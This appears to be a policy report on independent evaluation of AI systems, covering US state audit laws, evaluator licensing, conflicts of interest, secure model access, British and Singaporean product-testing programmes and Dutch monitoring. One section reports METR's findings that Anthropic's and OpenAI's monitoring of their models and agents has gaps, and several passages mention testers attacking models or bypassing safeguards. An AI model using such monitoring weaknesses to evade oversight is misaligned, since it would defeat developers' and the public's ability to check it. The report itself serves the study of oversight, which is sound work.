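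The auditor would not have to consider whether 70% was a sensible limit or whether the test was any good. AISI raised one model's score on cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points by spending two weeks improving its scaffold. If better elicitation raised the score as much in this example, the model would score about 75% and the company's rule would require the filters. An evaluator who tested the model directly might discover this.

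A compliance audit can still reveal that a company skipped a promised test, changed a limit shortly before launch or gave its safety staff no real authority. It also depends less on the immature science of testing, because it is much easier to establish whether a company ran a test than whether a model is safe.

But an audit of this kind can encourage vague promises. Under the Illinois General Assembly's amendment, a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so a developer that commits to strict, specific limits takes a greater legal risk than one that promises to "consider appropriate measures". The law curbs this vagueness by listing ten subjects the framework must cover and requiring companies to publish a justification for any material change, but it lets developers set the limits themselves.

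Both kinds of check also leave out most harms. A biased hiring tool could affect thousands of people and still fall far short of the legal definition of catastrophe. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) object that this focus on catastrophe follows the developers' priorities and neglects the organisations that use AI. They point out that the same model might screen job applicants in one office and draft emails in another, and only the first use may need an independent evaluation. Massachusetts would at least have its attorney general study whether to license evaluators for less severe harms.

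### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A voluntary review from October 2026 shows what the Massachusetts kind of evaluation might produce. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) was low.

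METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. This makes the conclusion much less reassuring, because capabilities are rising quickly and the risk may not stay low.

METR also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It could therefore conclude only that serious harm seemed unlikely for the moment, not that the models were aligned.

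Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public still cannot see these examples, so it has to trust METR's reading of them.

A compliance audit could have missed all of this, because Anthropic might have followed every step in its framework and still published a report that did not support its conclusion well. The Massachusetts amendment would require evaluators to judge how complete and rigorous a risk report is, whether its redactions are appropriate, and whether they disagree with its claims.

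The review is also evidence that an evaluator will sometimes publicly criticise a developer it depends on for access. In the same month, METR published a separate study that reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. But both companies had agreed to be examined, and developers with more to hide may refuse.

### What a compute threshold misses

The three states all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models had typically been too high.

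The laws may still cover Anthropic despite these figures, because a company with enough revenue is covered once it has trained a single model above the threshold. However, the duties mostly concern frontier models, so they might not apply to most of a covered company's products. In Massachusetts, an evaluator could have a right to test a large older model but no clear right to test a better one that the company had trained more efficiently.

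This gap will grow if training methods keep improving. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every year. If training a model takes 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026, twice the threshold, training an equally capable model in 2028 would take 5 × 10^25. The later model would fall outside the Illinois definition in the year the audits begin.

The Illinois amendment counts operations used in later fine-tuning and other material changes as well as in the original training run, so a company cannot stay under the limit by splitting the work into stages. It does not mention the computation spent on a large model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one, so a developer could argue that only the smaller model's own training counts.

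A compute threshold is useful because developers can estimate their compute before training starts and know whether the law will apply. Nobody can predict a model's abilities as precisely. But outsiders will struggle to check the compute figure if public estimates are as unreliable as Kaplan says, so an auditor should verify it.

Legislators could lower the computation threshold without burdening small companies, because the $500 million revenue requirement would still exclude them. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and the European Commission can also designate a model below it. Legislators could also apply the duties to a covered company's most capable models, regardless of how much computation they took.

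### Licences for evaluators

The usual American name for a licensed private evaluator is an independent verification organisation, or IVO. Kalkar and colleagues, most of whom work for organisations that evaluate AI, report that several states have begun to create them:

- **California** passed SB 813 in September 2026. Its Government Operations Agency will designate IVOs that can show expertise, independence and documented methods. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register by 2029.
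- **Connecticut** is setting up a pilot with up to five IVOs, which will assess AI systems against standards set by the state.
- **Virginia** has commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful.
- **Ohio** has a bill for a voluntary licence, which the state could revoke if an evaluator lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

California will license evaluators, but developers will not have to hire them. Illinois requires developers to hire auditors, who need no license but must have "demonstrated competence", including experience with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. A developer could choose a firm from California's list for its Illinois audit, but the Illinois amendment does not require this.

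*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53's first year, concludes that California needs a stronger supply of evaluators. SB 53 largely leaves companies to design their own safety practices and relies on others to verify what they report. If few people can do that, most of the documents the law produces will go unverified.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that the licensing body do no evaluations itself and license each evaluator only for particular kinds of work. A firm that is good at assessing AI tutors in classrooms would not automatically be allowed to assess a model's hacking ability. The licensing body would re-examine some evaluations at random, along with important ones and any that drew credible complaints. It could order a weak evaluation redone at the evaluator's expense and withdraw the evaluator's licence after serious or repeated failures.

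Licensing individual testers is harder than licensing accountants because there is no agreed set of methods to examine them on. An AI licensing body could partly solve this by borrowing from forensic science, where some laboratories mix simulated cases in with real ones so that analysts do not know when they are being tested. The body could give evaluators a model with a planted fault and see who finds it. This would test the evaluators' skill, but researchers would still need to show that the methods predict harm in real use. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it remains very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

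A licence can also do harm if it gives weak tests official authority. In Connecticut, a company that passes can use the result to support its defence in a civil lawsuit, which gives it a strong reason to look for a lenient evaluator. CDT warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

### Who chooses, who pays and for how long

In all three states the developer can choose its evaluator. The Illinois and Massachusetts texts forbid payment that depends on the findings, but an evaluator that hopes for next year's contract may still be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues compare this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that did not get the top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another, and many risky mortgage securities ended up with top ratings.

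They propose a compulsory fund. Companies would pay fees based on their size and the amount of work their models require. An administrator independent of both the companies and the evaluators would choose an evaluator for each job and pay it from the fund. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating contested tests, and neither the company nor the original evaluator could veto its use.

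The proposal goes further than American financial auditing, where listed companies must pay fees to fund the board that oversees auditors but still hire and pay their own auditors. Drug approval is a closer match. Manufacturers have paid fees towards the FDA's review of their products since 1992, but they don't choose the reviewer. Britain's financial regulator can require a firm to pay for a review by a "skilled person", and can appoint the reviewer itself.

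The fund's administrator might assign an evaluator that knew little about a company's systems, and a developer could fairly object to giving a firm with poor security access to its most valuable models. The administrator could also come under political or industry pressure. These problems seem more manageable than those that arise when companies can choose evaluators they expect to give favorable results, because a public authority can set rules for the administrator and audit its decisions.

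A Massachusetts proposal would require the attorney general to arrange public or pooled funding for evaluators to supplement other sources, but only if the legislature provided money. Until then, a developer could pay its evaluators at "reasonable market rates".

Neither the Illinois nor the Massachusetts text requires companies to change evaluators after a set number of years. Rotation would prevent a long and profitable relationship between a company and its evaluator, but each new evaluator would have to learn the company's systems from the beginning, and there are few qualified firms. American rules for listed companies compromise by requiring the lead audit partner to change after five years while allowing the firm to stay. The same rule would be easy to enforce here, because both states require the lead auditor to sign the report.

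### Conflicts of interest

An Illinois amendment would bar an audit if either the developer or the auditor had a financial interest in the other. This would rule out an auditor that owns shares in its client, but it is less clear whether it would rule out a firm that earns $2 million from auditing a developer and $20 million from advising it, because the amendment does not define a financial interest.

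A Massachusetts amendment would handle that case better. Before taking a job, an evaluator would have to certify its independence in writing to the attorney general and list its funding and any other current or recent work for the developer. It could not depend on the developer financially, though the amendment sets no limit on the share of its revenue that could come from the developer. Kalkar and colleagues also propose banning evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess, much as American law restricts what else a financial auditor can sell to a client.

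In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies, with access similar to employees'. Anthropic then worked with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. A large consulting firm has the staff to do many evaluations, but it may also want to sell other services to the companies it examines, or jointly with them.

Personal ties are harder to regulate. CDT researchers cited by Kalkar and colleagues say that evaluators and developers' staff often come from the same professional circles and share assumptions about which risks matter. People also move between the two groups. Singer and colleagues disclose that one contributor to the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. Such moves are not improper, but an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year has a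 reason to avoid offending it. A ban on taking such a job for a year or two would help, though it would make evaluation a less attractive career. Neither the Illinois nor the Massachusetts text includes such a ban.

### The right to publish

In Illinois the company redacts and publishes the auditor's report. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. Under the amendment, even the attorney general normally receives only the redacted copy, so state officials might not be able to tell if a company hid an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret.

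The Massachusetts evaluator would publish its own report within 30 days of giving it to the developer. This is a significant improvement on OpenAI's published contract terms, under which assessors need the company's written approval before publishing research. The report could be redacted on the same grounds as the company's documents, but the amendment has no provision for who decides when the evaluator and the developer disagree about a passage.

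Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the licensing body the full report, including confidential details, and sending disputes about technical findings to a separate panel of evaluators. The public would get a standard statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits. The developer could respond and correct problems, but unresolved disagreements would stay on the record.

They would also allow an evaluator to conclude that it had too little evidence to decide. Without that option, a developer might benefit from withholding information, because an evaluator that can report only "pass" or "fail" may feel unable to fail a model without proof, most of which the developer controls.

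A public statement should also identify the exact version of the system and how people would use it, so a company cannot advertise the result as if it covered later versions.

### Secure access to models

Illinois and Massachusetts would give outsiders all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work. Only Massachusetts expressly includes the models, which fits its requirement to evaluate them. Both would let the developer restrict copying and note-taking and require outsiders to work on its premises. These are sensible precautions around model weights, but an evaluator who cannot take notes will find it hard to write a detailed report or defend it later. Unlike the Illinois amendment, Massachusetts expressly requires the restrictions to be reasonable.

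How much security an evaluation needs depends on the kind of access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the British security institute RUSI, rated the dangers after consulting 39 experts. Google supported the project. These are some of the ratings:

| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental leak |
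|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send queries and read answers | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Read the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |

The ratings are expert judgements, not measured rates, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They show why a single rule for all access would work badly. Someone who only reads a model's internals cannot tamper with them, so precautions should mainly guard against copying and leaks. Someone who retrains a model needs an isolated copy, so the changes cannot reach the version customers use.

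Chat access has risks too, since a criminal could reuse any way around the safeguards that an evaluator discovers. Restricting evaluators to ordinary queries therefore denies them a lot of useful information without removing all the danger.

After Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its LLaMA model in 2023, the full model, including its weights, leaked onto a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues recommend familiar security practices, such as giving people only the access they need and ending it when the work is finished. They assign some of these tasks to the developer and others to the evaluator, so that neither can assume the other is handling them.

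A developer could still use security as an excuse to withhold evidence. Under the plan from Kalkar and colleagues, the evaluator would write down in advance what it wanted to find out and what access it needed. The licensing body would check that the request was proportionate. A developer that objected would have to suggest an alternative, and an independent arbitrator would make a binding decision. Neither the Illinois nor the Massachusetts amendment has such a procedure, so a dispute over access could last longer than the evaluation.

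An evaluator may also need information from a company it is not examining. Michigan's auditor general tried to examine an automated system at the state's unemployment insurance agency, but the agency depended on an outside developer for data and failed to supply complete and timely information. A law that covers only the organisation using an AI system could cause the same problem.

### Employees who talk to evaluators

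Evaluators need to talk to the people who built a system, even when they have documents and access to the model. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

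The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence does not show which account is right. A company has good reasons to control how its staff share secrets, even with a trusted evaluator. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more cautious with outsiders, and an evaluator is unlikely to know what they withhold.

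The state measures only partly address this. The Illinois amendment protects employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a grave danger or a violation of the act. It covers reports to state or federal authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to the outside auditor. Massachusetts would let evaluators ask the developer questions and require "reasonable responses", but the developer could choose who answered. Both states could protect employees who report to required auditors and evaluators, and give those outsiders a right to interview staff without a manager present.

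## Testing products where they are used: British regulators and Singapore

The American state laws deal with catastrophes that a frontier model might cause. A hospital buying a tool that summarises patients' notes worries about more ordinary failures, such as a summary that leaves out an allergy. Checking for these requires testing the product as well as the model inside it.

Three voluntary programmes try to test whole products in conditions closer to real use. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, runs AI Live Testing. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock for medical devices. In Singapore, the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a government agency, pairs companies with outside testers.

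| | AI Live Testing | AI Airlock | Singapore's pilot and sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designs and runs the tests | The firm, with help from the FCA and a testing company | The MHRA helps with the design, and the developer runs the tests | An outside testing firm, working with the company that uses the product |
| What taking part confers | Advice and support | Advice, with no change to the product's legal route to market | Experience of testing, with no certificate |
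| What the public sees | An evaluation report, due in early 2027 | Detailed case studies that the developers wrote | Methods and lessons, but not results |

### The FCA's AI Live Testing

AI Live Testing is for firms that have a mature prototype and want to launch it soon. Towers (2026), who heads the FCA's data science unit, explains in *AI Live Testing* that the FCA wants to help firms out of "perpetual pilots", in which they keep trying out AI tools but never put them into service. Towers says the programme examines whole products, including how firms oversee and evaluate them, rather than foundation models.

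The programme has three phases: discovery, framework validation and AI system testing, which includes a shared evaluation. The names suggest that the firm and the FCA first explore the product and its risks, then check the plan for evaluating it, and finally test it. Advai, a London company that specialises in automated testing, provides technical help.

The first cohort started in October 2025 and included NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows. The second cohort of eight firms started testing in April 2026 and included Barclays, Experian, UBS and Lloyds, the parent of Scottish Widows. Their products include support for investors, explanations of credit scores, payments made by AI agents, and tools for detecting money laundering (FCA, 2026). The second cohort was due to finish by the end of 2026, and the FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. Until then,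 outsiders cannot know what the firms measured or how well the products performed.

The clearest evidence so far of what the FCA has learned predates the tests. Its *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) covers 67 responses, only 15 of them from regulated firms. Respondents asked whether 90% accuracy was enough or a product needed 95%, and whether AI should match a human or do much better.

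A single accuracy figure isn't enough to answer either question. Suppose 1,000 out of a million payments are fraudulent. A tool that approved every payment would be 99.9% accurate but would catch no fraud. A bank would need to know how many fraudulent payments the tool missed, how many honest customers it blocked, and how the bank's existing system did on the same payments.

Respondents also said that suppliers of bought-in models may not reveal a model's known biases or margins of error, and may update it without customers noticing.

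Firms wanted "regulatory comfort", possibly through individual guidance. The FCA offers "clarity on expectations", "confidence in deployment" and a chance to shape best practice, but does not list approval among the benefits. It also planned a publication on good and poor practice. In June, the trade news outlet FOW (2026) reported that this was still due later in the year. The publication could help firms outside the programme sooner than the evaluation will.

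### The AI Airlock's seven products

The AI Airlock began with a pilot that ran from April 2024 to March 2025 and produced four case studies. For the second phase, the MHRA received 51 applications and chose seven products. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) sets out what the agency wanted to learn from each product.

| Product | What it does | A main question | How the Airlock examined it |
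|---|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Writes notes from recorded consultations | When does note-taking start to influence clinical decisions? | Tests and workshop |
| Nu and Aegis | Advises people on a weight-loss programme | When does a wellness app become a medical device? | Workshop only |
| Safe Summarisation | Summarises a hospital stay | How can NHS England monitor and update it safely? | Tests and workshop |
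| Eye2Gene | Predicts the gene behind an inherited eye disease | How can a developer monitor a tool when patients are few? | Workshop only |
| DeepX AI | Helps decide which skin lesions need attention | How can monitoring detect worse results for some skin tones? | Workshop only |
| PANProfiler Colorectal | Analyses tissue slides for bowel cancer | Which measures of accuracy suit an AI diagnostic test? | Tests and workshop |
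| Octopath | Analyses tissue slides for cancer | How should a developer evaluate and update it? | Workshop only |

The Airlock's "simulation" workshops were round-table discussions of invented scenarios. Only three of the seven products went through further testing. The "real-world" tests used past or synthetic data and stayed separate from patients' care, so they were not clinical trials.

Two safeguards in the TORTUS tests were less effective in real-world conditions than in virtual tests, so a developer that saw only the virtual results would have overestimated both. The first removes statements that the consultation does not support. It cut the share of text segments that strayed beyond the product's purpose from 2.2% to 0.3% in virtual tests (an 86% reduction), and from 2.9% to 1.3% in real-world data (55%). The second blocked attempts to manipulate the model in virtual tests, but had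 no significant effect in real-world conditions because users weren't trying to manipulate it.

Testers judge a product against a reference answer that they treat as correct, but that answer may be wrong. In the workshop's example, Octopath found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and a molecular stain suggested that many of the extra cells were in fact dividing. Testers who treat the pathologists' count as correct would mark those detections as errors. The stain or the patient's later health might be a better reference, but both take more work to obtain.

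The government has given the Airlock £1.2 million a year from 2026 to 2029, according to Health Business' *MHRA secures funding to expand AI testing programme*. Technical experts wanted 6 to 12 months for testing in future, because about five months had been too short.

### A tool that summarises a hospital stay

The best documented product test in the three programmes is that of Safe Summarisation, a tool NHS England built. The tool picks out quotations from the notes staff write during a patient's stay and turns them into a summary with four parts: what the patient reported, what staff observed, their assessment, and the plan. It also lists points for the clinician to check. The clinician can accept each part, edit it or have it rewritten from scratch.

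In the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), NHS England distinguishes two kinds of failure. The tool can fabricate something, such as a physical examination that nobody did, or leave out something important, such as an allergy. A doctor may find an omission harder to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong.

There is no single correct summary of a patient's notes, and experienced clinicians disagree about what is essential. NHS England therefore asked clinicians to use sample records to identify the facts they would expect a good summary to contain, which produced 49 questions. A language model answers each question twice, once from the full notes and once from the summary, and software scores how similar the two answers are in meaning. A score above 0.7 counts as a good match, and a person reviews any score below 0.4. If the notes contain an answer but the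 summary does not, the score is zero.

This turns a vague judgement into a repeatable test, but an AI model still produces the reference answers. If that model misses an allergy in the notes, the test will not penalise a summary that also leaves it out.

The sample consisted of synthetic notes, which clinicians reviewed in two written rounds and a workshop. They found that some types of note were missing, some abbreviations were unrealistic and the notes were too wordy. NHS England corrected these problems, but synthetic notes may still lack the contradictions and gaps found in notes from a busy ward. The tests also did not involve clinicians working under time pressure, and did not cover bias or the severity of errors.

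Nobody agreed on an acceptable error rate. Some of the Airlock's experts wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100, while clinicians admitted that they could not guarantee 99% accuracy themselves. NHS England argues that transcription is a poor comparison for summarising, because a summary requires judgement about what to include.

Its baseline came from *A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2024), a study known as CREOLA. About 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes contained fabrications, and 44% of those fabrications were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment, so about 0.65% of sentences contained a serious fabrication. If these errors fell at random, about 18% of 30-sentence summaries would contain at least one.

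A tool can lower its errors per word by writing longer summaries, without making fewer errors. NHS England therefore recommends counting critical errors per document. The CREOLA study comes from staff at TORTUS's developer, another Airlock participant, so an independent study would make a stronger baseline.

### The check after an update

NHS England wanted to know whether it could replace the underlying model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 without repeating the whole assessment. It first listed the likely differences, such as how the models reason and how often they refuse sensitive material. It then ran both models on the same two weeks of synthetic notes and compared their scores for support in the source notes, completeness, conciseness, readability and toxicity.

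The comparison used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the score at which the share of summaries falling below it differs most between the two models. If 30% of the old summaries and 45% of the new ones scored below 0.8 for completeness, the gap at that score would be 15 percentage points. With 100 summaries from each model, the largest gap would have to be about 19 points to be statistically significant, so the test could miss a fall that mattered to patients. "No significant difference" is therefore reassuring only if the sample is large enough.

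The new version was more complete and more concise, but less readable. NHS England had said in advance that no score should become significantly worse, so the update failed that criterion. But the readability grader scored the text for a reader with no clinical training, and the tool's main users include clinicians, so someone still had to decide whether the lower score mattered.

The grader was another weakness. Claude 3.7, the model NHS England was replacing in the summariser, marked the summaries from both versions, and nobody had calibrated its marks against clinicians' marks. When NHS England processed the same notes 500 times, the completeness scores varied so widely that it concluded the measure was probably inadequate. It had more confidence in the 49 questions.

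NHS England also tested whether its monitoring would detect a change in conditions by adding an invented disease to the notes halfway through a four-week period. The monitoring missed it, partly because the summariser could infer what the disease was from the surrounding text, and partly because the grader, also an AI model, had the same gap in its knowledge and so was a poor check on the summariser. The scores fell only after NHS England removed the symptoms and other context.

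NHS England wants to handle such updates through a predetermined change control plan, which sets out the permitted changes, the tests for each and how to return to an earlier version. It intends to self-certify Safe Summarisation as a Class I device, the lowest risk class. Britain's draft rules on these plans cover only devices overseen by an outside approved body, so nobody outside NHS England would have to approve this plan.

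Clinicians are the final safeguard. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* reports that some AI-written summaries contained errors, and concludes that staff must review them. But the Airlock's participants warned that people check less carefully as they come to trust a tool. NHS England proposes tracking how much clinicians edit the drafts. Fewer edits could mean that the tool has improved or that clinicians are reading less closely, so a hospital might also need to plant known errors in practice summaries to see whether clinicians catch them.

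Two London trusts already use a similar AI discharge summary tool on the same NHS data platform, according to EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* (2026). Digital Health's *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026) reports that doctors' groups wanted more evidence of its safety before a national launch. The tool may not be the same product as Safe Summarisation, but simulated tests alone would not meet the doctors' request in either case.

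### Singapore's outside testers

In Singapore, an outside firm tests the product instead of its developer. Between February and May 2025, the AI Verify Foundation brought together 17 organisations that were deploying AI products and 16 specialist testing firms. Some organisations and testers paired up themselves, and the foundation matched the rest. Sixteen of the products were already in use, seven of those only in trial versions or with selected users, so most of the testing was not done before release.

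The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how differently the testers approached each product.

| Product | Testing firm | What could go wrong | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changi General Hospital's medical report summariser | Softserve | Wrong facts or follow-up advice | Compared outputs with records that experts had labelled |
| Changi Airport's chatbot | Guardrails AI and PRISM Eval | Harmful answers or needless refusals | Simulated travellers and launched thousands of attacks |
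| MIND Interview's hiring tool | Fairly | Unfair treatment by sex or race | Compared outcomes between groups |
| Tookitaki's money-laundering assistant | Resaro | Wrong amounts, dates or names | Added errors and gaps to 100 ordinary queries |

The hospital test contrasts with Safe Summarisation. The product extracts facts from a patient's reports and recommends follow-up checks according to a medical guideline. Softserve compared the final output with an expert's answer and separately checked the extracted facts. Because the guideline is a decision tree, ordinary software could work out the recommendation that should follow from those facts. If the facts were right and the recommendation was wrong, the testers would know that the product had misapplied the guideline. Neither of the two extra checks needed an AI grader. A summary of a whole hospital stay does not follow a decision tree, so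 this method could check only parts of it.

Ready-made question sets were little use for problems specific to one product. Thirteen of the 17 teams struggled to find or create suitable test data. Most ended up with a few hundred test cases, and many teams needed 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. Many companies could manage that much work, but a few hundred cases cannot rule out a rare and serious failure.

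Guardrails AI's contribution to the report underestimates how many prompts are needed to detect rare failures. It states that about 10,000 are enough to detect, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. But 10,000 independent prompts would have only a 63% chance of producing at least one such failure. Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000.

### Experts and AI graders

Most of the Singapore teams used both human reviewers and AI models to grade answers. The foundation recommends AI graders because people cannot read thousands of answers, and simple software cannot judge whether an answer is complete or culturally offensive. But it advises testers to calibrate the AI graders against experts' marks, as AISI does.

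A grader can agree with experts on every easy case and still miss the few dangerous ones, so overall agreement is not enough. PwC, one of the testing firms, also warns that a model may be biased when it grades answers from its own family of models. PwC had not seen this in its own work, but NHS England's set-up carried that risk.

Experts have to define the measure before anyone automates it. A "faithful" summary could mean one that the source supports, or one that the source doesn't contradict. If a patient's notes do not mention sleep, "the patient sleeps well" meets only the second definition. A grader may also give every fact equal weight, even when an error in one fact, such as the number of polyps in a colonoscopy report, should make the whole summary fail. Participants knew they would need experts but underestimated how much of the experts' time the work would take.

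The AI Verify Foundation launched an ongoing sandbox in July 2025. Under the rules in its *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), results stay confidential between the tester and the company unless one of them asks to share them and the authorities agree. Other regulators may observe unless a participant refuses. In May 2026 Singapore announced a scheme to accredit testing firms, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). A hospital could take accreditation as evidence that a tester is competent, but not that a particular product is safe.

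### Who volunteers

Companies that volunteer for testing are probably more careful than those that do not. Suppose 20 of 100 similar products make serious errors in 1% of cases and the other 80 do so in 5%. If companies volunteered only the 20 safer products, a regulator would see an error rate of 1%, although the average across all 100 was 4.2%.

The programmes also choose among the volunteers. The FCA wants mature products and planned for only 5 to 10 firms in each cohort, though it was willing to take more to cover a wider range of uses. The MHRA selected different kinds of product that raised the same regulatory problem. Singapore's sandbox favours products that would teach its organisers something new. These choices make the cases more varied but do not bring in firms that avoid scrutiny.

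The Airlock mostly attracted early-stage products, so the bias is not always towards polished ones. Of its applications, 68% concerned prototypes or products at a pre-clinical stage, and 76% came from micro and small enterprises. Applicants also had to describe a regulatory difficulty, so companies whose products raised simple legal questions may have been less likely to apply.

This limits some conclusions more than others. The finding that an AI grader can miss an unfamiliar disease is useful even if the developer was unusually careful, but an error rate from the same trial is a poor guide to error rates across the market. To estimate those, regulators would have to test products they picked themselves, including ones whose makers would rather not take part, or track the whole sector after launch.

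### When the adviser is also the judge

A regulator that has spent months helping a company with its product may find it harder to take action against the company later. Its staff may trust people they know, or be reluctant to admit that their advice was poor. The company can also claim that it did what the regulator suggested.

The risk is most direct at the FCA, which both advises firms in AI Live Testing and supervises financial firms. Respondents to its consultation wanted the programme kept separate from supervision. As with the proposal to keep AISI apart from a new regulator, separation would make firms more willing to admit faults, but the testing team would still need to pass on evidence of serious harm. Separation could also protect the public, since supervisors would have no stake in the product's success.

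The MHRA is further removed from the decision to put a device on sale. Approved bodies assess higher-risk devices, while makers of most Class I devices certify their own. In the Airlock, the developers ran all the tests and wrote the case studies, which carry a notice that they are not MHRA policy. This arrangement makes it harder for a company to present the results as the regulator's verdict, but the published evidence comes from organisations with an interest in their products' success. NHS England was still frank about the weaknesses of its own tests.

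The separation is incomplete, because approved bodies advise the Airlock and attend its workshops. The MHRA also hired a research agency, Woodnewton, to evaluate the programme independently. Woodnewton found that participants were very satisfied but wanted the programme to produce clearer guidance. Its interviews, surveys and observation could not show whether the MHRA would treat participants leniently in future. The MHRA would address the risk of leniency more directly if it barred staff who advised on a product from later enforcement decisions about it.

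Companies can also use their participation as advertising. TORTUS's *MHRA AI Airlock Phase 2 Report* is a marketing page that claims the company's safeguard removes 92.7% of detected hallucinations in live use. The case study's real-world figure was a 55% fall in text that went beyond the product's purpose. The two figures measure different things, so both could be right, but a hospital that saw only the first might expect too much. Buyers can compare them because the MHRA published the case study.

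Singapore largely avoids the regulator's conflict because the foundation runs no tests and normally sees no results. But the testers have a commercial interest, and the sandbox's rules acknowledge that they may use it to win business. Because the results stay confidential, outsiders are unlikely to notice if a tester is lenient.

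## National bodies that track effects by sector: the Netherlands and the European Union

Trials with volunteers cannot show how often AI products fail across a whole market. A monitoring body tries to find out by collecting evidence wherever people use AI, including from organisations that would never volunteer for a test. It can also notice harm from many systems acting at once. On 10 October 2025, cryptocurrency prices fell sharply after news about trade relations between the United States and China. Many trading algorithms, each of which could have passed a test on its own, reacted by selling, which pushed prices down further. About $7 billion was lost in 40 minutes, $3.2 billion of it in the first minute.

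The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, uses this crash as an example in its national report on AI, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026). The authority has one of the longest-running public programmes for monitoring AI across sectors.

### A small directorate with a broad mandate

The authority mainly enforces privacy law. In January 2023 it also began coordinating the oversight of algorithms through a new directorate. According to the interior ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023), the directorate looks for risks that cut across sectors, helps supervisors work together, and develops shared guidance on what the rules require.

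The directorate's coordinating role gives it no power over other supervisors. The consumer and markets regulator has to act if an algorithm misleads consumers, and the digital infrastructure inspectorate deals with algorithms that keep telecoms networks stable. The data protection authority can itself halt an unlawful use of personal data or impose a fine, but only under privacy law.

The directorate's budget was €1 million in 2023, and the ministry planned to raise it to €3.6 million a year from 2026, partly to broaden its expertise. By comparison, AISI gets £80 million a year. Monitoring needs less computing power than testing frontier models, but €3.6 million is still not much for a body that has to track AI's effects across hospitals, schools, banks, employers and government.

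The directorate gets most of its information from others. It exchanges warnings with supervisors, researchers, civil-rights groups and companies, and has surveyed supervisors about the risks they see. It planned to map the country's existing complaints desks and check whether people could find them, instead of opening its own. Experts had warned that another desk might create a "jungle" of them, and it is not always clear at first whether a problem involves an algorithm.

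### The national report and its scorecard

The authority has published its findings about twice a year since July 2023. The sixth edition, from February 2026, covers recruitment in depth and also discusses elections, children's use of chatbots, finance, cybersecurity and government. It includes a scorecard of how well the country is managing AI.

| Area | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
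| Keeping up with the technology | Needs extra attention | Needs extra attention |
| Understanding and controlling new risks | Needs extra attention | Needs extra attention |
| Dutch AI research and industry | Needs attention | On course |
| Public trust and knowledge | On course | On course |
| Supervisors' rules and powers | Needs attention | Insufficient progress |
| Usable technical standards | Needs extra attention | Insufficient progress |
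| Registration and transparency | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
| Visibility of incidents and lessons from them | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
| Risk management and auditing | Needs extra attention | Needs extra attention |

The number of areas with the lowest rating rose from two to four in six months. But the ratings are the authority's judgements, and some are hard to interpret. For instance, the authority rates public trust as "on course" while calling that trust fragile. The scorecard also covers the country's preparations more than AI's effects, since no area includes a count of wrong decisions, injuries or lost jobs.

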